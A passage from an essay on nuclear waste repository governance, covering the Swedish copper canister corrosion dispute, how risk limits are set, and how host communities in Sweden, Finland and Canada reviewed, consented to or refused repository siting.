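The Swedish rules support much of her premise. People had to decide that the limit would protect a representative member of the most exposed group rather than the single most exposed person, that a small group could face ten times the usual risk, and that what happens to intruders could be left out. These choices do not follow from physics. The regulator published them all in its advice, so "hidden" is too strong a word, but someone who hears only that the dose is 0.17 microsieverts would not know about them.

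Averaging across generations is the hardest of these choices to notice. Suppose an earthquake is certain to break a canister eventually and harm one generation. If engineers know which generation, its calculated risk is high. If the earthquake could come at any time in a million years, each generation's average risk is low, although the harm to the unlucky one is the same. Specialists call it "risk dilution" when knowing less about the timing makes a repository look safer in this way. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recognises the problem and, for some events, asks for a separate calculation of the risk to people who live after the event. When SKB checked the effect on its earthquake scenario, spreading out the failure times roughly halved the dose at a million years, from 0.28 to 0.15 microsieverts. Both doses are far below the limit of 14 microsieverts, but a similar effect could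 matter for a repository closer to the limit.

Defenders of geological disposal reply that every option involves such judgments. Monitored storage is safe only if guards, regulators and funding last for centuries, which nobody can test in advance either. They add that a safety case is not meant to be a proof. Engineers deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, which favours the public as Shrader-Frechette wanted, and regulators hire outside experts to look for mistakes. The Swedish regulator hired about 30 to review SKB's application, according to Strömberg and Dverstorp.

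This is a good reply to her preference for storage, because uncertainty about rock doesn't justify confidence in institutions. It answers her complaint about values less well. Pessimistic assumptions protect people only if engineers know which assumptions are pessimistic, and risk dilution shows that this isn't always obvious. Outside experts can find a bad estimate of groundwater flow, but a geologist's training gives no special authority to decide whether a future driller should count.

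An organiser could give some of these choices to the lay panel. Participants could see the earthquake result both as an average over a million years and as the dose to people living after a canister breaks, then say which they think the limit should apply to. They could also decide whether the assessment should include intruders. Neither question requires them to check SKB's groundwater model, which they couldn't do in a weekend.

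## Presenting an unresolved dispute: copper corrosion in Sweden

SKB's dose calculations depend on how long copper lasts in deep groundwater. A small group of researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm believes SKB has the chemistry wrong, and has argued the point with the company in journals, at workshops and before a court. The Swedish authorities had to explain this dispute to politicians and residents who could not repeat the experiments.

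### Why SKB chose copper

Each canister will have a copper shell 50 millimetres thick around a cast-iron insert. Oxygen corrodes copper, but the groundwater at repository depth contains almost none, and the oxygen that workers seal in with the clay will run out. After that, the main threat is sulphide, a form of sulphur dissolved in the groundwater. In SKB's corrosion scenario, sulphide corrodes all the way through the shell only where the clay has eroded.

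This reasoning assumes that water itself does almost nothing to copper. In principle, copper can take oxygen from water and release hydrogen:

2Cu + H₂O ⇌ Cu₂O + H₂

The reaction runs in both directions, so it stops once the hydrogen reaches a certain pressure. Hedin, Johansson and colleagues (2019), most of whom work for SKB, explain in *Supplementary information on canister integrity issues* that standard data put that pressure at about a millionth of a millibar at room temperature. By then hardly any copper has corroded. Corrosion continues only if something keeps removing the hydrogen.

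### What the KTH researchers reported

Gunnar Hultquist reported in 1986 that copper produced hydrogen in oxygen-free water, and other laboratories contested the result within a few years. The dispute resumed in 2007, when Peter Szakálos, Hultquist and colleagues published new measurements. They put copper and water in a lower chamber, pumped the air out of an upper one, and separated the two with a foil of palladium, which lets through hydrogen but no other gas. The hydrogen in the upper chamber levelled off at up to 1 millibar, about a million times the expected pressure.

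Hultquist had also left copper foil in water for 15 years in two sealed glass vessels. The copper turned black in the vessel with a palladium seal, which let hydrogen escape, but not in the one that kept the hydrogen in. This would be expected if hydrogen normally stops the reaction.

A pressure of 1 millibar can be explained only if copper and water form a compound more stable than any known. The KTH group suggested that this compound was a copper hydroxide without a regular crystal structure, but had not isolated it. Szakálos and Grinder (2009) maintained in *Thermodynamics and kinetics of copper corrosion in oxygen free water* that their results did not change the known thermodynamics. SKB and several other experts thought that a new stable compound would contradict those thermodynamics.

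### What would settle the question

In November 2009 the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, a scientific committee that advises the government, brought the parties together for a workshop in Stockholm. SKB, KTH, the regulator and the council jointly chose the panel of four specialists. The council's report, *Mechanisms of Copper Corrosion in Aqueous Environments* (2009), records that the two sides agreed on how copper reacts with oxygen, sulphide and chloride. The workshop also concluded that, in theory, pure water can corrode copper to some extent. The two sides disagreed about how far the reaction goes before hydrogen stops it, and whether it would matter at Forsmark.

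Panel members wanted somebody to identify the unknown compound, measure how fast it formed and test copper under realistic conditions. Ronald Latanision, an American materials scientist, recommended using a laboratory with no stake in the repository and independent funding. He cited two earlier results that had contradicted accepted science. "Polywater", a supposed new form of water, turned out to be an experimental error, but a French finding that very pure water could crack a nickel alloy was later confirmed around the world.

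Gaik Khuan Chuah, a chemist in Singapore, proposed a joint study by KTH, SKB and a neutral third party, because the KTH researchers knew best how they had obtained their results. Critics often cited an earlier attempt to repeat Hultquist's work as a failure, but Szakálos told the workshop that the experimenter had succeeded after asking Hultquist for details. Chuah thought it regrettable, if true, that nobody had published the success.

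The panel members had ties to the dispute. Chuah had written a paper with Hultquist in 1989, and David Shoesmith held a research chair partly named after Ontario Power Generation, which owns much of Canada's used fuel. Letting each side help choose the panel did not remove such ties, but made it hard for either side to dismiss the result as biased towards the other.

Specialists who met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were less receptive. According to minutes published by the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (2010), they generally thought the findings were controversial and did not seem to apply to a repository, where the groundwater contains sulphide.

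### Repeating the experiments

SKB paid chemists at Uppsala University to rebuild the two-chamber experiment with purer materials, and to look for corroded copper as well as hydrogen. In *Copper in ultrapure water*, Ottosson, Boman and colleagues (2016) are frank about their difficulties. In their first apparatus, hydrogen leaked through the edges of the palladium foil, and the steel walls gave off so much hydrogen that it could have hidden any from the copper. They rebuilt the apparatus with thinner walls and baked the steel, which cut the hydrogen from the steel to about a tenth.

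They then found no significant hydrogen above the background from clean copper, and no corrosion products on copper that had spent up to 29 months in water. Samples scratched with silicon carbide seemed to give off more hydrogen. The Uppsala group found grains of the abrasive stuck in the metal and discounted the result, partly because scratching with diamond had no such effect.

Micans, a laboratory in Gothenburg, used a simpler method, also funded by SKB. It sealed copper and water in test tubes at 70°C for up to three years and measured the gas above the water. Only the type of copper that SKB intends to use for its canisters kept producing hydrogen. But that copper produced hydrogen at a similar rate without any water and stopped after an hour of baking in a vacuum, which showed that the hydrogen had already been in the metal.

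The corrosion in the 15-year experiment also has a plausible explanation, since air probably leaked into Hultquist's vessel. According to Hedin and colleagues, a researcher named Ollila repeated the experiment in an oxygen-free atmosphere and saw no corrosion, but the copper did corrode when Ollila left a vessel with a palladium seal in ordinary air.

Some results were less clear. In one brief experiment, Becker and Hermansson detected hydrogen with copper in the chamber and none without it. According to SKB, leftover oxygen used up the hydrogen in the run without copper. Szakálos and others also criticised how the Uppsala group had controlled the gases and prepared the copper, and the group published a reply.

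The regulator later asked John Scully, an American corrosion scientist, and Timothy Hicks, a British consultant, to review the evidence. *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information* (Scully, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) found that nobody had reproduced the pressures KTH reported, although many measurements were close to the limit of what instruments could detect. SKB funded the two main replications, so they fell short of what Latanision had asked for. Still, several different methods gave the same answer, which is strong evidence against extensive corrosion by pure water.

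### How much copper is at stake

SKB also calculated how much copper would corrode if the KTH measurements were right. From the rate at which hydrogen appeared, it estimated a loss of about 1 millimetre in a million years, or 2 per cent of the shell's thickness. The KTH researchers' own figures are much higher. The last column of the table is based on a steady rate of corrosion.

| Basis of the estimate | Copper lost per year | Copper lost in a million years | Time to get through the shell |
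|---|---|---|---|
| SKB's conversion of KTH's hydrogen measurements | About 1 nanometre | 1 mm | 50 million years |
| KTH researchers' estimate in 2015 | 10–100 nanometres | 10–100 mm | 500,000 to 5 million years |
| Szakálos's comparison with industrial cooling systems | About 1,000 nanometres | The whole shell | 50,000 years |

SKB says that KTH's own data do not support the 2015 estimate. Shoesmith told the council that Hultquist and Szakálos had not fully examined the literature on cooling systems. These objections may well be right, but SKB's statement that the reaction would be harmless even if it existed depends on them. Participants who hear only about the 1 millimetre would think the critics had conceded the point.

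SKB kept investigating even though the figure was small. Hedin and colleagues write that if the reaction existed, it would reveal a lack of basic understanding of how copper behaves in water, even if it did no serious damage. A lay panel should hear this too, because a mistake harmless in itself can give people grounds to doubt other parts of a safety case.

### From pure water to sulphide

By the late 2010s, the critics were more worried about other processes. Sulphide might cause small, deep pits in the copper (pitting) or cracks where the metal was under tension (stress corrosion cracking). Absorbed hydrogen might make the metal brittle. Radiation from the fuel might make all of this worse.

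The so-called sauna effect might add to the damage. The fuel will heat the canisters to as much as 95°C, so groundwater that seeps in could evaporate and leave salt beside the copper. The rock at Forsmark is unusually dry, and the clay may take thousands of years to become saturated. SKB sees the dryness as an advantage because little water means little sulphide, but the critics see it as a danger because salt can keep building up until then. SKB answers that the vapour will condense in cooler clay nearby, so little salt can collect.

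Szakálos and Leygraf (2019), in *Review of SKB:s Supplementary Information on copper canister integrity issues*, predicted that up to 40 per cent of the canisters could fail within 100 to 200 years, mainly because hydrogen would weaken the copper. The regulator went well beyond inviting comments from its critics. It commissioned both this review and the one by Scully and Hicks, and published them in the same volume. It had earlier hired Szakálos to work on *Corrosion of copper canister* (Szakálos and Seetharaman, 2012), and had published Hultquist's experiments in *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen* (Hultquist, Graham and colleagues, 2013).

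Scully and Hicks agreed with SKB about pure water and largely about the sauna effect, but they thought that nobody had properly explained some shallow pits seen in experiments. They also criticised the usual test for cracking, in which a machine slowly stretches a copper bar until it breaks, because a crack that takes decades to develop would not have time to appear. SKB reported cracks only when sulphide reached the copper about 10,000 times faster than it would in the repository. That result is reassuring, but the test cannot rule out slow cracking at lower rates. Scully and Hicks recommended monitoring already-cracked samples over long periods.

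### The court and the regulator

SKB applied for its licences in March 2011. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) reviewed the application under nuclear law, almost entirely in writing. The Land and Environment Court reviewed it under environmental law and also held public hearings, where opponents could challenge SKB in person. According to WISE International (2017), an anti-nuclear network, the hearings lasted five weeks in autumn 2017. They took place in Nacka, near Stockholm, and in the two municipalities that would host SKB's facilities. Environmental groups and municipalities had received financial support to follow the issue, and SSM later acknowledged that their questions had improved its review.

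On 23 January 2018, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) and the Land and Environment Court both advised the government. SSM's *Pronouncement on repository applications made to the Swedish Government* (2018) recommended approval. The court (2018) unanimously found the repository permissible only if SKB produced further evidence on five questions about the canister: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting, stress corrosion cracking, hydrogen embrittlement, and the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement. The court also wanted long-term responsibility for the repository to be settled.

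The court began with SKB's calculation, then collected the uncertainties that had emerged from the documents and testimony. It asked whether each uncertainty SKB had left out was large enough to cast doubt on SKB's claim to meet the legal risk limit. The clay and the rock passed this test, but the canister failed, even though the court accepted that SKB's calculated risk was far enough below the limit to leave some room for error. The court reached this finding without deciding that the KTH researchers were right.

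SSM had weighed much the same science by a different standard.

| | Court | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What SKB had to show | That the remaining uncertainties were small compared with the risk limit | That it had the potential to meet the safety requirements |
| When SKB had to show it | Before the government's decision | In stages, with a new review before construction, test operation and routine operation |
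| Research after the decision | Did not count | Expected |
| Corrosion by pure water | Considerable uncertainty that SKB had left out | Not a major concern |

SSM and the court both listed pitting, cracking and embrittlement. SSM wanted SKB to deal with them at the next stage of licensing, while the court wanted answers before then. The court reasoned that SKB, as the applicant, carried a heavy burden of proof. SSM argued that research on such a long-lived project could never be complete on a given date.

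SSM and the court had not seen all the same documents either. SSM noted in 2019 that it had examined technical material on the canister that SKB had not submitted with its application under environmental law. The court may therefore have had some of its doubts because it lacked this material.

Björn Dverstorp, a member of the regulator's staff, also wrote in a June 2016 memorandum, quoted by WISE International, that after thirty years of work on the canister it was "hardly convincing" for SKB to make guesses about what further development might solve. The court made a similar complaint. SSM's approach protects the public only if the regulator is prepared to refuse permission for a later stage, after SKB has spent billions of kronor on tunnels. Stopping the project then would be much harder than asking for more evidence in 2018.

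Each party gave the public its own version of that day. On SKB's website, *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* (2018) described SSM's answer as "a clear yes" and the court as positive in several important respects. In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* (2018), its managing director did admit that the company had not fully answered the court's questions. MKG, the environmental groups' nuclear waste office, told readers that the court "said no". A lawyer for the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation called it a victory for the whole environmental movement, according to the Nuclear Heritage Network's *Final repository plans in Sweden failed* (2018). A reader of either side's account would have missed that the court's answer was "permissible if" and that SSM's approval was also conditional.

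### From the court's questions to construction

SKB submitted further evidence in April 2019. It now accepted that it could not completely rule out one form of local corrosion where the clay had eroded. When it added this corrosion to its calculation, the peak dose hardly changed.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) again recommended approval that September. In its *Remiss av Svensk Kärnbränslehantering AB:s kompletterande yttrande i ärende om tillståndsprövning* (2019), it explained that whether copper reacts with pure water at all had not been decisive, because the repository would contain sulphide and the reaction was at most barely measurable. As well as whether a process existed, SSM asked what drives it, whether it could break a canister, how many canisters it might affect and when, and whether the repository would still meet the risk limit. A lay panel could put these questions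 to both sides without knowing any electrochemistry.

SSM also said openly that one of its two groups of corrosion reviewers was much more critical of SKB than the other. MKG publicised the more critical group's views under the headline *Distinguished copper researchers critical in a report ordered by SSM*, which was accurate but left out the reviewers who had largely agreed with SKB.

The next argument was about a field test in SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö, where SKB had buried heated copper in clay and had recently dug up samples after 20 years. MKG's *Svar rörande kvalitetssäkring och redovisning av resultat från LOT-försöket* asked for the results to be quality-checked and published in time for the government's decision. In March 2021 the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2021) concluded that the test added no significant new information.

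Östhammar, the host municipality, had still taken no position in December 2019. According to SKB (2019), it referred to SSM's judgment on the canister. Its council voted for the repository in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022. The case then returned to the Land and Environment Court to set conditions, since the government had already decided permissibility. The court granted the permit in October 2024. GPS Daily's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site* reports that the court expected operations to last about 70 years. MKG appealed, but SKB began surface work three months after the permit. Excavation still awaits SSM's approval.

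Östhammar's deference to SSM suggests that the municipality kept some confidence in the regulator despite the dispute, but it tells us much less about residents. To learn whether the dispute changed residents' trust, researchers would need their answers to the same questions from before and after January 2018, and would have to measure trust in SKB separately from trust in SSM and the court. The final approval is poor evidence of trust, since people may accept a repository for other reasons, such as thinking they cannot change the decision.

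### Putting the dispute before a lay panel

An organiser should begin by writing down the exact claim in dispute. "Scientists disagree about whether copper corrodes" covers at least three claims: that pure water can corrode copper at all, that it does so a million times more than standard data predict, and that many canisters at Forsmark will fail within two centuries. The workshop accepted that the reaction was possible in theory, but the replications are strong evidence against the million-fold claim. The prediction of early failure depends mostly on sulphide and hydrogen. Someone who hears that the replications failed could easily think this refuted all three claims.

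Each side should then say what it accepts from the other. SKB accepts that some local corrosion is possible where the clay has gone. The KTH researchers accept that enough hydrogen will stop the reaction with pure water. Asking for these concessions in writing, and letting the other side check them, would keep participants from spending an afternoon on points nobody disputes. It would also show how many specialists hold each view. Giving two speakers equal time would wrongly suggest that specialists are evenly split on pure water, but leaving out the critics would hide the points on which Scully and Hicks were also dissatisfied.

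Participants also need to see how the answer affects the radiation dose. If Szakálos and Leygraf are right and 40 per cent of the canisters, about 2,400, fail early, the dose on SKB's newer figures would stay just under the Swedish limit of 14 microsieverts a year. It would take about 2,600 failures to reach the limit. But SSM's outside experts, using SKB's older and more pessimistic assumptions about how the material reaches people, had calculated a dose of 300 to 1,000 microsieverts if every canister failed. On their figures, 2,400 failures would give 120 to 400 microsieverts, roughly 9 to 29 times the limit.

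So even if participants knew how many canisters would fail, they could not say whether the repository would meet the limit without knowing why the two dose calculations differ. SSM accurately described the dose its experts calculated as comparable to natural background radiation, but it is also many times the legal limit, so an organiser should give both comparisons. Both calculations also assume that only the canisters are lost, while Szakálos and Leygraf expect the clay to be damaged as well.

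The organiser should also ask both sides which result would change their minds, and check that the proposed test could produce it. The 20-year field test could not settle the argument about pure water, which started the dispute. At SKB's rate of 1 nanometre a year, copper would lose 0.02 micrometres in 20 years, while leftover oxygen and other known causes typically remove 0.2 to 10 micrometres in such tests. A field test is more useful for checking Szakálos and Leygraf's most alarming claim, that corrosion inside the metal could penetrate a canister within a few hundred years. If that took 300 years at a steady rate, the corrosion would be more than 3 millimetres deep after 20 years, which a careful examination ought to find.

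Some questions will remain open when a decision is due, so the panel has to know what standard of proof applies and who can still stop the project if later evidence counts against it. Participants could be asked whether they would demand the evidence first, as the court did, or let the work proceed in stages, as the regulator did. They may reasonably give different answers for a surface building, which SKB can abandon, and for the first canister of fuel, which it would have to bring back to the surface.

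## Giving communities their own experts and the right to refuse

The councillors of Östhammar could not repeat the copper experiments, nor could most of the people who will live near the repository. But a municipality can have specialists test the claims it cannot check itself, if it has money to hire them and the implementer has to answer their questions. The right to refuse gives the implementer a reason to answer properly. Sweden gave prospective hosts both money for review and a veto. Finland gave them a veto but little help in using it. Canada offered both, though only the communities that NWMO recognised as hosts could refuse.

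### Two Swedish municipalities say no

Storuman and Malå, two thinly populated municipalities in northern Sweden with no nuclear industry, were the first volunteers to reach a decision after SKB's 1992 invitation. SKB carried out a feasibility study in each, and residents then voted on whether SKB should continue. About 70 per cent voted no in Storuman in September 1995, and about 54 per cent voted no in Malå two years later.

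Both referendums were advisory, so SKB could have asked again a few years later, or argued that people had rejected a further study rather than a repository. Instead it withdrew from both places, which showed other municipalities that it would respect a refusal. It was able to withdraw because it had already concluded that suitable rock was common in Sweden. An implementer with only one candidate site would find it much harder to accept a refusal.

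The refusals also affected where SKB looked next. *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* describes how, from 1995, SKB turned to communities that already hosted nuclear facilities as the most feasible sites. Olsson, in *Experiences from consent based siting in Sweden*, lists the eight municipalities that SKB studied. All except Storuman and Malå either had such facilities or were close to a municipality that did. Later evidence of Swedish consent therefore comes mostly from people who had lived near nuclear plants for years, and is a poor guide to how other communities would respond to the same offer.

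*Lokalsamhällets beslutsfattande om kärnavfallet*, a Swedish study of the Storuman and Malå decisions, raises the question of whether direct or representative democracy suits such a choice. Everyone can vote in a referendum, but few voters have time to question SKB in detail. Councillors can question it for years, though residents then have to rely on them.

### The Oskarshamn model

Oskarshamn, on the Baltic coast, relied on its council. The municipality already had three reactors, the national interim store for used fuel and SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö. SKB needed a permanent site for the fuel, and Oskarshamn would be left with a full store if nobody else took the fuel. Each therefore had a strong interest in the other's decisions.

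The municipality developed what became known as the Oskarshamn model. The whole council followed SKB's study, and working groups of politicians and residents went through the material with help from consultants the municipality had hired. SKB, the regulators and the municipality discussed together what the environmental assessment should cover, but each made its own decision afterwards. The municipality treated environmental groups as a resource and the regulators as its experts. It also promised to keep questioning SKB until it got clear answers.

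In 2002 the council allowed SKB to drill, with a list of conditions. Tierp, near Östhammar, narrowly refused that spring, and SKB dropped it too. Berggren and Persson (2014), in *Public Involvement and Participation in Site Selection for Spent Nuclear Waste*, write that Oskarshamn and Östhammar had been active in the process since 1994. Both writers were municipal officials describing their own work, but twenty years is long enough for a small municipality to build up people who know the subject, which a weekend panel cannot do.

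The money for this came from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which is managed by the state and financed by reactor owners through a fee on nuclear electricity. Municipalities could claim the cost of following SKB's work and informing residents, and from 2005 environmental groups could also apply for support. The industry therefore paid its critics but could not choose or dismiss them. Even *Model or Muddle?*, a sceptical account of Swedish waste governance, gives the system for financing disposal and decommissioning much of the credit for the country's results.

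The review money paid for reading, meetings and consultants, which was enough to find a weak argument but not to run a corrosion laboratory. When the dispute over copper came to depend on new measurements, the municipalities had to rely on experiments that SKB or the regulator had paid for, or on the KTH researchers.

Swedish law also gave the host council a veto. *Nuclear waste state of the art report 2004* (2004) links the veto to municipalities' general right to decide on land use and where industry is located. The government could override a refusal only if the facility was of great national importance and no better site was available, but it has never done so for a repository.

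Östhammar planned a local referendum for March 2018 and called it off after the court asked for more evidence about the canister. The council decided the matter itself in October 2020. In that year's local poll, 82 per cent of respondents favoured SKB's plans, according to *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*, a British government news story. With a majority that large, a referendum would probably have gone the same way. Because the veto was still in force, the council could wait more than two years for SKB's additional evidence and the regulator's opinion of it.

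### Stretching an expert's claims

Hiring an expert does little for a community if the implementer can choose which questions to answer. In the late 1990s Sweden's two nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI, funded a pilot project on making nuclear waste decisions more transparent, which produced the RISCOM model. Andersson, Westerlind and colleagues developed the model further in a project for the European Union, described in *Transparency and Public Participation in Radioactive Waste Management* (2003).

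The model draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone trying to reach an understanding with others implicitly claims that their statement is true, that making it is legitimate, and that they are sincere. Listeners can challenge each claim. The RISCOM researchers used the term "stretching" for questioning an implementer in public, from several sides, until people can see whether the claims are justified. The table applies the idea to SKB's calculated dose from canister corrosion, using invented questions.

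| What the question tests | Example | Who might ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | What would the dose be if 2,400 canisters failed within two centuries? | A corrosion scientist hired by the municipality |
| Legitimacy | Who decided that a yearly risk of one in a million is acceptable? | A councillor or resident |
| Sincerity | Has the company told its owners about the same doubts it has told us? | An environmental group that has followed the company for years |

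People without training can ask the second and third questions, and the answers can help them judge the first. For example, if a company describes its doubts differently to its owners and to the public, residents have a reason to check its chemistry more closely.

Someone other than the implementer has to run the session. *Local and regional public involvement in the Swedish site selection process*, a slide deck on the Oskarshamn model, notes that different bodies have organised the stretching at different stages, "but never SKB". It also lists SKB's shift from a technocratic attitude towards more dialogue among the reasons for success. The organisers need enough authority to make a speaker return to a question, so a regulator or municipality is a better choice than a hired facilitator whose next contract depends on the implementer.

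SKI and SSI used the ideas in public hearings on site selection. Andersson, Wene and colleagues designed the hearings and also evaluated them, in *Design and Evaluation of Public Hearings for Swedish Site Selection* (2003). People tend to judge their own designs favourably, so this is a weak test. People from regulators, waste companies, consultancies and a university wrote the final RISCOM II report. They included someone from SKB and someone from Posiva, but no one from a municipality or environmental group.

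Some of the project's findings were nevertheless inconvenient for its sponsors. Participants in British dialogues appeared to make very little use of the information organisers gave them. The researchers advised using such material mainly to explain the dialogue's purpose and its place in the decision. They also thought environmental groups brought energy and competence to stretching but should not stand in for the public. That distinction is fair, because MKG can ask better questions about copper than most residents can but was not elected to say what risk they should accept.

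Some Swedish social scientists questioned the country's reputation for dialogue, arguing that SKB mainly demonstrated its method and that the public's role was to watch. This criticism fits the laboratory tours, but it fits the 2017 court hearings less well, since the court later demanded more evidence on several points raised by SKB's critics. However, the critics needed a court to get that result, and stretching at a municipal meeting does not have the same power to demand evidence.

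### Finland's early decision

Posiva conducted its environmental assessment between 1997 and 1999 at four candidate sites, two beside nuclear power stations at Eurajoki and Loviisa and two inland at Kuhmo and Äänekoski. Finnish law required Posiva to inform residents and let them comment, so there were public meetings and written submissions. But Posiva ran the exercise, and in May 1999 it submitted the finished assessment together with an application to build at Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki. Anyone who commented on the finished assessment was responding to a choice Posiva had already made.

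Eurajoki's council approved the repository in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7. The government then gave its decision in principle, and parliament ratified it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. A Finnish municipality's veto is absolute, so it is formally stronger than the Swedish one, but it applies only at this early stage. When the council voted, it had a preliminary safety opinion from STUK, but nobody had yet tunnelled into the rock at Olkiluoto. The government granted the operating licence in October 2026, almost 27 years after the council's vote.

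The licence covers about 3,300 canisters of fuel, and World Nuclear News reports that Posiva expects disposal to continue until the 2120s. Responsibility for the fuel passes to the state after closure. Posiva must submit an updated justification of long-term safety within ten years, so STUK can still demand changes or stop the work, but Eurajoki has no further veto.

Matti Kojo, Tapio Litmanen, Markku Lehtonen and other social scientists who have studied Finland's smooth siting think acceptance rested mainly on trust in the state and its regulator, local people's long experience of nuclear work, and the benefits Eurajoki stood to gain. They think deliberation contributed much less, although other countries have admired the case and often taken it as a success for public participation.

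The history supports the view that participation was not the main cause of acceptance. Eurajoki officially opposed a repository until the mid-1990s, when it began to see one as a source of tax revenue and jobs. In 1999 Posiva agreed to lease a local manor and lend the municipality money for a new home for elderly people. All four candidate municipalities went through the same assessment, but support was higher in Eurajoki and Loviisa, which already had nuclear power plants, than at the two inland sites. If participation had been the main cause, support should have been more similar across the four.

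Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen (2021) compare Finland with Sweden, where the main public hearings on the construction licence did not take place until 2017 and 2018. Finland had no equivalent to Sweden's review funding, and Eurajoki's council relied heavily on STUK. Residents' silence after a decision is also hard to interpret. They may have been satisfied, or they may have concluded that nothing they said would make a difference any more.

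None of this means that Finns were wrong to trust STUK. A resident may reasonably leave the chemistry to a competent, independent regulator, and STUK has worked hard to check Posiva's case. But Eurajoki had no separate way to find out if STUK was mistaken. Oskarshamn, which also regarded the regulators as its experts, could pay someone else to review their work.

### Canada's volunteers

NWMO opened its search in 2010. It first considered 22 potential sites, according to BLG's *Canada's first deep geological repository site is selected* (2025). By the end of 2019 two areas remained: the farming municipality of South Bruce in southern Ontario, and an area near Revell Lake in the north-west of the province, between the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. NWMO paid communities to study the project under what it called "Learn More" agreements.

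In each area, a municipality and an Indigenous nation both had to agree. The table shows how they decided and includes an earlier vote on a different repository that affected expectations.

| Community | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saugeen Ojibway Nation | January 2020 | Whether to support Ontario Power Generation's separate repository for less radioactive waste | 170 yes, 1,058 no |
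| Township of Ignace | July 2024 | Whether the township was willing to host | Unanimous yes from the council |
| South Bruce | October 2024 | Whether to declare the municipality a willing host | 1,604 yes, 1,526 no |
| Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | November 2024 | Whether to go on to detailed study of the site | Yes; totals not released |

The 2020 vote showed that a refusal could stop a large project at a late stage. A federal panel had recommended the repository in 2015, and the nearby municipality of Kincardine supported it. But Ontario Power Generation had promised not to build without the consent of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site. It kept the promise and abandoned the plan. Because the company is also NWMO's largest member, communities considering whether to host used fuel had some reason to think their own refusal would be respected.

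In Ignace, the council decided after a poll of residents. Mugglehead reported that the council's unanimous vote angered some local people who were worried about the environment. South Bruce held a referendum. Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024) reports that 51.2 per cent voted in favour, a margin of 78 votes, so 40 people changing sides would have reversed the result. Such a result can satisfy a simple majority rule, but it is a poor basis for telling a community that it has agreed to something lasting 160 years. Under a rule requiring 60 per cent, announced beforehand, it would have counted as a no.

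Nobody found out what the narrow majority would have meant in practice. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation also had to agree to a repository in South Bruce, and it did not expect to vote until 2025, according to ANS's *South Bruce votes yes on hosting Canadian repository*. NWMO wanted to choose by the end of 2024, and it selected the Wabigoon Lake and Ignace area on 28 November, ten days after Wabigoon Lake announced its result. The timetable favoured the area where both communities had already answered, though the South Bruce vote would have been a reason to look elsewhere anyway.

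Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) said in its press release that members had voted on whether to progress to a "site characterization process", meaning detailed study of the rock and surroundings. The result is easy to misreport, and Sarnia News Today quoted the nation as saying that the yes vote "does not signify approval of the project". Members voted in person and online. *Wabigoon says "yes" to NWMO site selection process* (Davidson, 2024) reports that the exact totals were not public. A nation is entitled to keep its ballot private, but outsiders then cannot tell whether support was overwhelming or as narrow as in South Bruce.

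NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024) announced the two communities as hosts for the future site. That description can be accurate even though Wabigoon Lake kept the final decision for itself. The nation agreed to be the host while the project goes through review, including a review under its own Anishinaabe laws. Readers who saw only that it had "voted yes" would not know that the decision was still open.

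### Court cases and the federal assessment

Eagle Lake First Nation asked the Federal Court in December 2024 to overturn the choice of site. Its *Notice of Application* (2024) argues that Revell Lake also lies in its territory, and that NWMO refused to recognise the nation as a host without ever publishing the criteria. Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake were one people when they signed a treaty in 1873, and their harvesting areas still overlap. Eagle Lake met NWMO at least ten times between 2017 and 2024. It alleges that NWMO excluded it because some members had expressed concerns, and says it would have held a referendum if recognised.

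These are one party's allegations, and the court has yet to test them. Eagle Lake's claim that its reserve is only marginally further from the site than the two hosts is one of the weaker ones. The reserve is about 79 kilometres from the site, while the hosts are about 70 kilometres apart with the site between them, so they must on average be a good deal nearer. But the claim about territory doesn't depend on where the reserve is, and the complaint about missing criteria would be serious even if fair criteria had led to the same decision.

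NWMO began the federal assessment in January 2026 by filing its first description of the project. Kate Kempton, Eagle Lake's lawyer, told a reporter that a judge would find it harder to stop the project as more money went into it. According to The Narwhal, the assessment agency replied that only the proponent could suspend the time limit. The court case still had no hearing date in mid-January.

NWMO's *Response to Correspondence Regarding the Deep Geological Repository Project* (2026), sent to the nation's leaders in March, invites Eagle Lake to help choose what the assessment should measure and says that the nation did not reply to an earlier invitation. It offers meetings, studies and influence over monitoring, but not the right to refuse. For Eagle Lake, the dispute was about that right, and taking part could look like accepting the lesser status.

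A ruling on another project has since weakened the legal position of nations that are not hosts. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal rejected Kebaowek First Nation's challenge to a low-level waste store at Chalk River. According to nuclear-news, the court held that Canada's law on the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights guides future legislation but does not require existing laws to incorporate the declaration's standards. Eagle Lake's application relies partly on the view that those standards are already Canadian law. It also relies on constitutional duties and procedural fairness, which the ruling may not affect.

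In World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026), the government explains that the proposed listing of the repository as a project of national interest would move the regulatory focus "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed". Wabigoon Lake voted to find out whether the project should proceed. If ministers settle that question before the studies are complete, they may remove much of the reason for doing the studies, even if they keep every formal promise to the nation.

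Ministers can answer that NWMO spent fourteen years finding willing hosts, and that the waste will not become safer while departments duplicate reviews. Coordinating permits would be an improvement, but a government could do that without promising the result. The Fort Frances Times article *Full vetting on waste plan urged* reports that people have until 15 January 2027 to comment on the listing, and that environmental groups want a full assessment first.

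### Do payments buy consent?

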